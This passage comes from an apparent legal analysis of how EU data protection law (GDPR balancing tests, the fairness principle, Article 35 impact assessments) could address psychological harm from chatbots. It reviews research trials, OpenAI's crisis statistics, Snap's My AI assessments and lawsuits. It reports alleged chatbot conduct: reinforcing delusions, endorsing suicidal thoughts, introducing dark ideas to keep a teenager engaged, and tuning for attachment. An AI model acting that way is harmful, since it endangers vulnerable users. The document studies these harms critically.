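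This reasoning covers too much, however, because a chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, so every harmful reply results from processing in some sense. By the same reasoning, a navigation app that sends a driver down a flooded road would have harmed him by processing his location, and data protection authorities would have to supervise the quality of its maps.

A more useful comparison is between the reply and what the model would have written to a stranger who typed the same message. If the stranger would have received the same answer, the user's data did little to cause the harm, and a complaint about the answer is really about the product. If the stranger would have received a safer answer, the difference comes from the provider's use of the user's data, which is clearly processing.

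The examples in Opinion 28/2024 mostly fit this distinction. When an employer uses AI to pre-select job applications, or a platform uses it to block someone's posts, the system treats a person in a particular way because of data about that person. None of the examples is clearly about a chatbot that gives everyone the same bad answer. The closest is a model that recommends inappropriate content to vulnerable people, but recommendations usually depend on what the system knows about the person receiving them.

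### Three harmful replies

#### A dangerous diet

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to lose weight quickly, and it gives her a diet that would put anyone in hospital. The provider processed her message, and perhaps her account details, but this did not make the answer more dangerous, because the chatbot would have given a stranger the same diet. If she had run the same model on her own computer, the GDPR would not have applied to the conversation, and the diet would have harmed her just as much. An authority could mention this reply in a balancing test, but it would add little weight.

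An authority might argue instead that the provider made the model dangerous by training it on users' chats. Providers depend on legitimate interest most for training, so the balancing test would apply. But the test would be of the training, where the interests that count are those of the people whose chats the provider used, and the dieter may not be one of them. The EDPB tells authorities to distinguish between people in the training data and people whose data the provider processes while the model is in use, and to consider the risks to each group.

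At a provider that trains on nearly everyone's chats, the two groups largely overlap. Even so, the dieter's own conversations would have had almost no effect on the model that harmed her. An authority could argue that the provider should weigh its users' interests collectively, since it trains on their data collectively. The EDPB lends that argument slight support by saying it may be relevant whether a provider uses someone's data only to personalise that person's service or to change the service for all customers. But this remark is about what users can reasonably expect, so it would be a weak basis for a rule about harm.

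#### A remembered fear

Over several months, another user has told a chatbot that she thinks her neighbours are spying on her, and its memory feature has stored this. When she mentions that a parcel has gone missing, the chatbot suggests that the neighbours may have taken it.

The chatbot would have been more likely to tell a stranger to ring the courier. The harmful part of the reply comes directly from the stored data, without which the chatbot would probably not have mentioned the neighbours. The user is vulnerable, the data includes information about her mental health, and the provider has combined it with a new message. Almost every factor that the EDPB lists counts in her favour.

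Her expectations are harder to assess. For models that adapt to what people tell them, the EDPB considers it relevant whether users knew they were providing personal data so that the model could adjust its responses. She probably did know, since providers advertise memory. But someone who expects a chatbot to remember that they are vegetarian may not expect it to bring up their worst fear when a parcel is late.

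The EDPB has since considered a similar case in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The DSA, or Digital Services Act, is the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms use recommender systems, which may draw on users' data, to choose what to show them. According to the guidelines, it "cannot be excluded" that showing someone particular content in this way is a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR, notably where the consequences may be serious. Article 22 restricts decisions that a company makes about people solely by automated means and that significantly affect them. A chatbot that draws on stored confidences to choose what to tell someone does something quite similar.

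This analogy would help the user, but it would take her case outside the balancing test. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, so legitimate interest cannot justify them. The analogy is therefore more useful as evidence that the EDPB is willing to treat the content a person sees as a consequence of processing.

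The provider's legal basis is again a problem. If the user turned memory on herself, the provider will say that remembering is part of the contract. But OpenAI claims legitimate interests for suggestions and tailored features, and an unprompted remark about the neighbours looks more like a suggestion than a response to an instruction. If she had described her fears an hour earlier in the same conversation, the reply would depend on her data just as much, but the legal basis would almost certainly be contract.

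#### A lie about a teacher

A third user asks a chatbot about his former teacher, who has never used it, and the chatbot falsely says she was convicted of fraud. Or he uploads a photograph of her and asks for a sexualised version, and the chatbot produces one.

In this case it is hard to separate the processing from the product, because the output is personal data about the teacher, even though it is false, and producing it is processing. She has no contract with the provider and has not consented, so legitimate interest is the only realistic basis. The EDPB lists defamation as a possible consequence of processing, and deepfakes as a practice that providers should limit. The user may be exempt, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal activities, but under recital 18 it still applies to companies that provide the means for such activities.

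The provider can count its users' freedom of expression in its favour. That may be enough to justify a satirical poem about a prime minister, but it seems unlikely to justify the photograph. The teacher also has a strong objection under Article 21, but she can raise it only if she finds out.

The test therefore works best for people who never chose to use the chatbot. However, the claim is mainly about users, and their strongest case is the one involving the remembered fear.

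### How much the guidance is worth

Opinion 28/2024 does not bind companies or courts. The EDPB had at most fourteen weeks to adopt it, and the national authorities had no common position on the subject. It answers general questions about AI models, and a provider can reasonably argue that its sentence about "inappropriate content" was never meant to decide a case about companion chatbots.

National authorities are less free to ignore the opinion. Under Article 65 of the GDPR, if an authority does not follow an opinion of this kind, another authority concerned or the European Commission can refer the matter to the EDPB, which can then make a binding decision. An authority that refused to consider the consequences of processing at all would risk such a dispute, but one that considered them and gave psychological harm little weight probably would not, because the opinion's wording is permissive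 on this point. Authorities "should" consider the further consequences of processing, but those consequences "may" include risks to fundamental rights, and the model that recommends inappropriate content "may" endanger mental health.

So the Opinion permits, but does not oblige, an authority to count the harm. Authorities do use this kind of discretion in other fields. The trade news site PPC Land reports that most of the companies in the EDPB's 2026 digest of decisions on legitimate interest failed at the balancing test. Being able to argue from a general factor such as vulnerability therefore has some value, even without a rule about chatbots.

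### Benefits to users

Benefits count in the balance as well as harm. The EDPB says that AI models may have a positive impact on the same rights they endanger. For example, a model may support people's mental integrity by identifying harmful content online, or help them find information or get an education. If the processing benefits data subjects, an authority may take this into account and may decide in the provider's favour as a result.

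For a chatbot with a great many users, how an authority combines the effects on different people could be decisive. The chatbot might comfort a large number of lonely people and make a small number much worse. The GDPR contains no formula for adding these effects together, and a provider will naturally present them as a total. An authority can answer that it should look separately at groups that the processing affects differently, as the EDPB's 2024 draft allowed, and that people in a mental health crisis are such a group.

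The processing objection also limits what a provider can claim. If harm counts only when it results from the use of personal data, the same must be true of benefits. A provider defending its memory feature can point to people who like being remembered, but it cannot count every benefit of chatbots while attributing every harm to the product rather than the processing. In the example of the parcel, the authority would weigh the memory feature's benefits to users against its harms to them. That comparison is much more even than weighing a few breakdowns against all the benefits of ChatGPT.

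### The "law of everything"

Purtova (2018) argued in *The law of everything* that almost any information will come to relate to someone, because the definition of personal data is so broad and data analysis and smart devices are spreading so fast. The GDPR would then apply to nearly everything, which she considered well-meant but impossible to maintain. *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the 'Law of Everything'* (2023) replies that the concept of personal data is broad but not limitless.

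That dispute is about which information the GDPR covers, and there is little doubt that it covers a logged-in conversation with a chatbot. The claim instead stretches the balancing test. If every bad effect of a digital service counted there, a data protection authority could rule on whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice, and before long on whether it teaches mathematics properly. Authorities have few staff who could judge either, and providers could not know in advance which faults might make their processing unlawful.

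The comparison with a stranger removes most of this worry. It leaves the dangerous diet to product safety and liability law, and brings in the parcel and teacher cases, which plainly raise the GDPR's ordinary concern with how people's data is used. Purtova's position also doesn't clearly support providers who want a narrower law. She welcomed the broad definition for the time being, and proposed eventually giving up the distinction between personal and other data, letting all data processing trigger protection, and working out how to scale that protection.

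### Mitigating measures

If the harm outweighs the provider's interest, the provider can add mitigating measures, which the EDPB says should suit the circumstances and the model's intended use. For models already in use, it suggests filters that stop a model from generating personal data, watermarks on AI-generated output, and erasing data beyond what the law requires. For training, it suggests measures such as replacing names with fake ones, leaving time between collecting a dataset and using it so that people can exercise their rights, and letting anyone opt out without giving a reason. It also tells authorities to consider whether the provider has published its balancing test.

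The output filter would help the teacher, but nothing on these lists would do much for the woman with the neighbours. The measures in the EDPB's 2026 draft on web scraping concern the collection of training data, so they would not help her either. But none of the lists is exhaustive, and her provider could choose from several other measures:

- showing her what the chatbot remembers and letting her delete it
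- letting memories about her state of mind expire after a few weeks
- using such memories only when she refers to them herself
- training the model not to build on suspicions it finds in memory
- turning memory off by default for children

Training the model differently changes its behaviour directly. The other measures change its replies by changing the information it has about the user. A provider could adopt any of these measures without conceding that a data protection authority has the power to regulate replies.

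According to Wery, the provider can now also count safeguards that the GDPR already requires, such as encryption. But if measures have to suit the circumstances, as the EDPB says, a safeguard against one risk should not offset a different risk. An authority would have to insist on this, because a long list of safeguards can look impressive.

Limiting memory can also backfire. A chatbot that keeps no record of what its user has said about her fears loses the reason to answer her carefully, and it might treat the missing parcel as a puzzle to solve. The safest chatbot for her could be one that remembers her condition and responds to it sensibly, which means processing more data about her health. Data minimisation favours processing less, and the provider would also need an exception under Article 9, as explained in the previous section.

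### Unlawful interests and unfair processing

Two other GDPR rules could apply to harmful replies without any balancing. The first is that the provider's interest must be lawful, which is the first step of the legitimate interest test. In a footnote to Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB gives examples of laws that authorities should consider at this step, such as the Digital Services Act's rules against targeting advertisements at minors and the AI Act's ban on manipulative practices. A provider whose interest breaks such a law cannot justify the processing by pointing to benefits or adding mitigating measures.

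The interest is hard to establish because providers rarely say that they want to manipulate people. A provider could say that its interest was developing "a conversational agent to assist users", which is the EDPB's own example of an interest that may be legitimate, and that any manipulation was an unintended result of how it trained the model. The authority would have to show that the real interest was narrower, such as keeping users talking by exploiting their loneliness. It can rely on the rule that a company must articulate its interest clearly and precisely, but it would probably also need internal documents.

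The other rule is the fairness principle in Article 5, which the EDPB describes as barring processing that is "unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the data subject". Like the other Article 5 principles, it applies even to replies that a provider generates under its contract with the user.

The fairness principle faces the same objection about processing, because the processing itself must still be detrimental, so the dangerous diet remains a weak case. The word "unjustifiably" also suggests that an authority would weigh many of the same things as in the balancing test, including benefits and safeguards, but without three steps to guide it. A provider could also argue that the principle is about being honest with people about their data, since the EDPB closely connects fairness with transparency.

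Even so, fairness may be the better argument for the woman with the neighbours. Her provider would probably rely on contract as its legal basis for a memory feature that she switched on herself, so the balancing test would not apply. The provider would still have to explain why using her fears in this way was fair to her.

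## The evidence that chatbots cause psychological harm

An authority needs evidence that a chatbot harms its users, whether it uses the balancing test or the fairness principle, and the evidence so far is uneven. Researchers have run trials lasting up to a month and mostly found small effects, some of them good. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of a mental health crisis. Families have sued over deaths, but no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, according to Moen (2026), whose review of court records, *ai chatbot lawsuits*, appears on an app maker's website.

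### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants, whose average age was about 40, used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned each person one type of conversation: open-ended, personal (such as what they were most grateful for) or impersonal (such as how history shaped technology). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which means compulsive use with bad consequences.

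On average, participants in Fang and colleagues' month-long ChatGPT trial ended it less lonely but also socialising less, though both changes were tiny. The trial had no comparison group that stayed away from chatbots, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain them.

The comparisons between the nine groups are more reliable, and they don't support the view that a warmer chatbot does more harm. People who spoke to the expressive voice ended up less dependent than people who typed, by 0.11 on a scale of 1 to 5, though the advantages of voice faded with longer daily use. People who had personal conversations, the kind most like those with a companion chatbot, became slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but also less dependent. These figures adjust for how long people used ChatGPT, which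 differed between the groups, so they are a little less trustworthy than an unadjusted comparison would be.

The finding that best supports the claim is that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. But beyond the required five minutes, participants chose how long to chat. Someone who is becoming lonelier for other reasons may well chat more, so we can't tell from the trial which came first.

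Participants in the trial also used the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. Those who had were more dependent at the end. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. A companion app provider therefore can't use the trial's small effects to show that its heaviest users are safe.

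*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) examines the same trial. According to the rest of its title, such support shifts people's preferences even when they have not chosen it. If so, a provider can't treat users' enthusiasm as proof that its chatbot is good for them, because the chatbot may have produced some of that enthusiasm.

### Warmer models and stronger attachment

The trials most relevant to a provider's choices are those in which researchers changed the model's behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking" in measured steps. At the most relationship-seeking settings, it joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. In the main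 trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones raised people's sadness at the end of a conversation by 6 points out of 100 and their sense of being understood by 10 points. Reliance on the AI rose by less than 3 points. People grew more attached to the AI over time even as they enjoyed it less. They found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychosocial health.

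Because participants were randomly assigned to versions, this is good evidence that a provider's design choices can cause attachment, but much weaker evidence that they cause illness. A six-point rise in sadness at saying goodbye is not a disorder, and Kirk and colleagues accept that attachment also deepens in healthy friendships. Their participants were a cross-section of British adults, so the results may not hold for people in a crisis. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm models, so a provider can't assume that avoiding extreme warmth makes its chatbot safe.

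Kirk and colleagues also conclude that short-term ratings, which companies typically use to train models, overestimate how much people will like a warm model in the long run. This is useful to an authority because providers rely on legitimate interest for training. But Kirk and colleagues adjusted the model directly rather than training it on chats, so an authority would still have to show that a provider's training on its users' conversations produces the same warmth.

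The researchers also decided at random whether the model could see a participant's previous chats. This memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the model. The result gives little support to providers who want to show that users value memory, or to critics who want to show that it draws them in.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial, in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. A trial of this size could easily miss effects as small as those found at MIT, but a provider would still cite it.

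### A year on Character.AI

Dependence may take longer than a month to cause harm. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and to increasingly confide in the chatbots and treat them as companions. Sustained use was associated with spending less time with other people in person, which was in turn associated with lower well-being.

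These links are very small. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity at the start had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, through continued use. Zhang and colleagues found no significant direct link between early use and later well-being. They measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbot displaced friends or whether people who were losing friends turned to the chatbot.

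The dropout rate was 63%, largely because many participants had left the website where they were recruited. Heavy users were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the correction could only use what the first survey measured. It could therefore fail to account for people who dropped out because they had a breakdown between the surveys, or because they recovered and deleted the app.

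According to the study, harm may build up from a pattern of use even when no single exchange is harmful. A data protection authority that looked only for harmful replies would miss this harm, and so would a provider that only filtered them.

Other research is no clearer. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness in the moment by making people feel heard, but also that heavy, dependent use makes it worse, particularly for people with little support from others. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed and suggests that the effects depend on users' circumstances and habits. The result of the balancing test therefore depends largely on whether an authority considers isolated users separately or accepts the provider's average across all users.

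### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives October 2025 estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis. It also compares an updated version of GPT-5 with the previous one on three sets of deliberately difficult conversations.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Acceptable replies, previous version | Acceptable replies, updated version |
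|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

At these rates, about 1,500 of every million users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in their conversations each week. This figure doesn't measure how many people the chatbot has harmed, because many will have been ill before they used it and some may have got useful help. OpenAI adds that these conversations are so rare that small changes in method change the estimates a lot, and that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms.

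The previous version's low scores come from tests that OpenAI built around cases its models handled badly, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. For real conversations, OpenAI published only relative improvements. Unacceptable replies fell by about 65% in conversations about suicide, by about 65% in those about psychosis and similar conditions, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. OpenAI did not publish the original failure rates, which a regulator would need most, because a 65% fall from one reply in ten leaves far more harm than the same fall from one in a thousand.

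OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians, but it defined what counted as acceptable and ran the tests itself. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so a provider could dispute the results of even an independent test. The figures are also more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to how chatbots answer people in crisis today.

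The publication still helps an authority, because a large provider can hardly claim that it can't count such conversations or change how its model responds to them when OpenAI has done both.

### Deaths and lawsuits

In an early case, in Belgium in 2023, a man in his thirties took his own life after about six weeks of intense conversations about his climate change fears with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow told the Belgian newspaper La Libre that he would still be alive without the chatbot. The death led to a complaint, but her view of the cause is not a court finding.

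Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US constitution. She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects, such as a lack of age checks, rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. This is similar to the GDPR's distinction between how a company uses data and what its model writes.

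The judge decided whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would support a claim, not whether they were true. The parties then settled, and Garcia permanently dropped the case on 15 October 2026, three days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions significant revenue problems as well as the lawsuits. Moen counts the Florida decision as the only substantive ruling among the cases he reviewed.

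OpenAI now faces 33 lawsuits grouped before one judge in a San Francisco court, up from twelve in February 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs in the first twelve cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and therefore not subject to the stricter law on defective products.

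Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father, brought one of these suits over the death of his 15-year-old son in April 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted to keep the boy engaged. He also alleges that when the boy asked whether he should kill himself, the chatbot did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. Tech Justice Law (2026), the group representing him, announced two other suits against OpenAI at the same time. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

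Causation can be hard to settle even within one family. A man named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and two lawsuits blame ChatGPT. OpenAI objected to defending both, but The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let them continue. He reasoned that whether the chatbot caused Adams's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's.

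State governments have also sued under consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October with suits that share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Courts had not ruled on any of these suits when Moen finished his review.

These cases can show an authority how severe the harm may be, which randomised trials can't, because it would be unethical to assign suicidal teenagers to a harmful chatbot. They can also show exactly what a chatbot wrote, if the transcripts become public. But they don't show how often such deaths happen or how many of those people would have died anyway. They are also a poor sample, because only a minority of bereaved families look through the chat logs and fewer still find a lawyer.

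### What the evidence has to prove

To get damages under Article 82 of the GDPR, a person has to show that they themselves suffered harm "as a result of an infringement". American law is similar. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims will depend largely on causation and the facts of each case. A research trial that finds a small average effect on loneliness is almost no help to a plaintiff, because it can't show why a particular person died.

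In the balancing test, an authority considers how likely harm is among the people whose data the provider uses, and how severe it would be. It can therefore find that a provider took an unacceptable risk without establishing why a particular user died or identifying anyone the chatbot made ill. The CJEU took a similar approach to gambling addiction in the tennis case. Experimental trials are reasonably good evidence of such risk. Unproven lawsuits are weaker evidence, but they still count because a provider that has read about several similar deaths can't easily call the next one unforeseeable.

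The burden of proof also helps, because the provider holds most of the relevant data. It can count crisis conversations, test its model's replies to them, and compare users with and without memory. If it has done none of this, it has little basis for telling an authority that the risk is low. Missing evidence is a particular problem for children, because Article 6(1)(f) gives their interests special weight. Kirk and Zhang studied adults, while several of the lawsuits are about teenagers, so a provider with many young users would be unwise to rest its assessment on those studies.

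The provider has to show only that its users' interests don't override its own, not that its chatbot is harmless, and mixed evidence may be enough for that. Suppose its written assessment cites the word-game trial, the fall in average loneliness in the MIT study and a list of safeguards. If an authority pointed to the link between heavy use and dependence, the provider could correctly answer that lonely people may simply use chatbots more. The EDPB's final guidelines favour leaving a reasonable assessment alone, so the provider would probably win that argument, and a court reviewing the authority's decision might well side with the provider.

 

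The evidence against a provider is strongest when the possible harm is severe, the provider could have foreseen it and a remedy is cheap, as with bad replies to suicidal users. Slow harms such as growing loneliness are much harder to prove because the measured effects are small and have many other possible causes.

### A worked balance

Suppose a companion chatbot has 500,000 weekly users in the EU. The numbers in this example are invented, although two are close to OpenAI's figures.

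- Each week, 0.2% of users have a conversation that shows signs of a crisis, which makes 1,000 conversations.
- Before safeguards, the chatbot replies badly in 10% of them. After safeguards the rate is 3.5%, a fall of 65%.
- One bad reply in a hundred makes someone's crisis seriously worse.

If a chatbot gives 100 bad replies a week before safeguards and 35 after, and one bad reply in a hundred makes someone seriously worse, then about 52 people a year become seriously worse before safeguards and about 18 after. The one-in-a-hundred rate is the least certain assumption, because no study has measured it. If the rate were one in a thousand, the totals would be about 5 and 2.

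An authority can't simply weigh these totals against the provider's interest, because it must assess each use of data separately. The table shows how much harm each use adds.

| Use of data | Added harm before safeguards | Added harm after safeguards | Assumption that decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing replies | 100 bad replies a week | 35 bad replies a week | The legal basis |
| Memory | 20 bad replies a week | 5 bad replies a week | How often replies fail with memory off |
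| Tuning for longer use | 2,500 more dependent users | 500 more dependent users | Whether the tuning causes the dependence |

#### Producing replies

All the bad replies belong here, and they are the most serious harm in the example. But if the legal basis is contract, the balancing test would not apply even at a failure rate of 50%, or 500 bad replies a week.

If the provider relied on legitimate interest instead, the harm to the 52 people would matter a good deal, especially since a known safeguard would spare about 34 of them. The provider could still argue that most of the bad replies would have been just as bad for a stranger who typed the same message.

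#### Memory

The effect of memory is best judged by comparing the same chatbot with the feature on and off. In the table, the assumed rates of bad crisis replies are 10% with memory on and 8% with it off, so memory adds 20 bad replies a week. With safeguards, such as training the model not to build on remembered fears, the assumed rates fall to 3.5% and 3%.

Suppose that the rate with memory off is 12%, because a chatbot that has forgotten a user's last crisis often misses the signs of the next one. Memory then prevents 20 bad replies a week, so a change of four percentage points in one assumption makes the same evidence count in the provider's favour. Kirk and colleagues tested memory with ordinary adults, and their findings on its appeal don't settle which rate is right for people in crisis.

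The provider could find out by running both versions on the same test conversations. If it relies on legitimate interest for memory and has never run that comparison, the burden of proof ought to count against it.

#### Tuning for longer use

Suppose the provider also trains its model on users' chats to make conversations last longer, and relies on legitimate interest for this. Before the change, 1% of users (5,000 people) are heavily dependent on the chatbot. Afterwards, 1.5% (7,500) are. With safeguards, such as break reminders and a limit on how warm the model can become, the share is 1.1% (5,500).

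The balancing test clearly applies, and the provider's interest is weak, since longer conversations mostly serve its revenue. If the tuning caused all 2,500 extra cases, the provider would probably fail the test without safeguards. If it caused 500, the result would be much closer. An authority would also need to persuade a court to weigh users' interests collectively.

But the provider may say that the tuning caused none of the extra cases, and that lonelier people happened to join the app that winter. A simple count before and after can't refute this. Kirk and colleagues' finding that warmth can cause attachment makes the provider's explanation less plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the tuning.

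Companies often test a new version of a model on a random share of users before releasing it to everyone. If this provider did so, its records may show whether the tuned version made people more dependent, and an authority can demand them. If it measured only how long people used the chatbot, it has evidence that the tuning served its own interest but no evidence that it protected its users' interests.

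## What impact assessments require and what they have changed

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. A provider that has tested how its chatbot answers people in a crisis should have recorded the results there. The assessment could be some of the best evidence an authority gets, because the provider writes it about its own product, usually before anyone has complained.

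### When a provider has to write one

The company itself first decides whether its processing is likely to pose a high risk, based on its nature, scope, context and purposes. Article 35 mentions new technologies in particular and always requires an assessment for large-scale processing of sensitive data. A popular chatbot meets that description because its users tell it so much about their health.

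A small companion app would normally need an impact assessment even if it didn't process data on a large scale. The European authorities' common guidance, hosted by the Romanian authority on dataprotection.ro, lists nine warning signs, and two are normally enough to require an assessment. Such an app would show at least three: it uses new technology, it handles highly personal data, and some of its users are vulnerable, a group that includes children and people with a mental illness.

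The assessment has to contain at least four things:

1. a description of the processing and its purposes, including any legitimate interest the provider is pursuing
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
4. the measures the provider plans to take against those risks

Thomas Helbing's *Carrying Out a Data Protection Impact Assessment* explains that the provider then repeats the steps, assuming the measures are in place. If it has a data protection officer, the in-house adviser whom the GDPR requires many companies to appoint, it must ask for that person's advice, but the company remains responsible. The provider must also review the assessment when the risk changes. A provider that learns of several deaths linked to chatbots like its own would have good reason to do so.

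If a high risk remains after the provider has taken measures to reduce it, Article 36 requires the provider to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and it can use any of its powers, including a ban on the processing.

The provider therefore avoids the consultation if it rates the remaining risk as medium, and it has considerable room in choosing that rating. In the previous section's invented example, a companion chatbot with safeguards still made about 18 of its 500,000 users seriously worse each year. The risk to an average user is about 1 in 28,000 a year, which the provider could call remote. But it is practically certain that the chatbot will seriously harm somebody. Article 35 makes the scope of the processing relevant, which favours looking at all users together,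 but it gives no formula for rating the risk.

### How it differs from the legitimate interest test

An impact assessment covers high-risk processing on any legal basis. This is its main advantage over the legitimate interest test for restraining harmful chatbot behaviour, because providers mostly rely on contract as the legal basis for producing replies, and the balancing test does not apply to that basis.

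The assessment also covers a wide range of harm. Article 35 refers to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons" and omits the words about protecting personal data that cause difficulty in Article 6(1)(f). The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes this to mean people's general rights and freedoms, and expects companies to consider any harm or damage that the processing may cause. The harm must still come from the processing, so a provider could again object that a dangerous answer did not come from the processing if anyone would have received it.

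Failing an impact assessment has weaker consequences than failing the legitimate interest test. A provider whose assessment finds a high risk has to reduce it or consult the data protection authority, and a provider whose assessment is poor can generally fix it by writing a better one. The maximum fine for breaching Article 35 or 36 is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is half the maximum for processing without a legal basis.

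The GDPR does not require companies to publish their impact assessments, and they rarely do. Researchers and users who suspect that a chatbot is harmful therefore usually can't check which harms its provider foresaw.

### Snap's five assessments of My AI

The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), on Snapchat's My AI, is the fullest public account of a chatbot's impact assessment. It applies the UK GDPR, whose rules on assessments are almost identical to the EU's.

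Snap completed its first assessment on 24 February 2023, three days before it launched My AI for paying subscribers. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 made up about 35.5% of the chatbot's daily UK users over the next seven weeks. On 19 April, Snap opened My AI to everyone in the UK.

The ICO asked informally to see the assessment. Snap declined, calling it a "live document", so the ICO issued a formal notice in May. By the time the ICO received complete copies on 5 June, more than three months after the launch, there were four versions.

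#### What was missing

The early assessments rated each risk in a table with single words and gave no reasons. They did not properly explain how Snap used conversations for advertising, how long it kept them or which sensitive data they were likely to contain. The ICO found from Snap's records, including a daily log of problems with My AI's responses, that the chatbot was processing data about users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation.

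Snap had written that the risks would be "compounded" for teenagers, but the first two versions of its impact assessment contained no measures specifically for them. Snap also relied on a warning not to share sensitive information, which users saw in a notice when they first opened My AI. It later moved the warning to a support page without recording why.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap. *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) emphasised the combination of new technology and children's data. If the notice had become final, Snap would have had to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the ICO confirmed that a new assessment complied with the law. In practice that would have meant switching the chatbot off.

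#### What Snap added

Snap sent a fifth assessment less than seven weeks later. It described step by step which data went to OpenAI, whose model produces the replies, and to Microsoft, which supplies the advertisements. It gave reasons for its ratings and listed safeguards that Snap had considered and rejected. A separate part dealt with teenagers.

Two of the seven general risks Snap identified are close to the harm at issue here. One was that My AI might give inappropriate, harmful or misleading responses. The other was that teenagers might rely on it too much, including for emotional support, and become isolated or lonely. The ICO treated both as proper subjects for a data protection document. This supports counting harm from a chatbot's replies, though not very strongly, because Snap was trying to satisfy its regulator and had no reason to dispute whether such harm counts.

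The decision reports Snap's ratings for some of the risks in detail:

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Before measures | After measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers see unsuitable content, including advertisements | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
| Teenagers do not understand how My AI uses their data | Probable | Significant | High | Low |
| Users share sensitive data | Probable | Significant | Medium | Medium |
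| Excessive profiling harms vulnerable teenagers | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |

The third risk has the same likelihood and severity as the first two but was rated lower before Snap's measures. Perhaps "probable" there meant that users would share such data, not that harm would follow. The ICO did not comment on the difference. No risk remained high after Snap's measures, so Snap had no duty to consult the ICO.

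In May 2024 the ICO decided that the fifth assessment complied with the law. It was careful not to endorse Snap's conclusions. It made no finding on whether Snap's legal bases were valid, whether it kept data for too long, or whether users really are "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine, as Snap maintained. (The Cologne court later concluded that My AI's opening message encouraged people to share personal information.)

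In a British case about police use of facial recognition, the High Court said an impact assessment requires "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". An assessment fails if it rests on a demonstrably false basis or is clearly inadequate, so a regulator that merely disagrees with a provider about how likely harm is will find it hard to show a breach.

#### The entry marked "high"

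All four early versions of Snap's impact assessment rated the remaining risk to teenagers as high and marked it "accepted". Because of that rating, Snap should have consulted the ICO before launching My AI.

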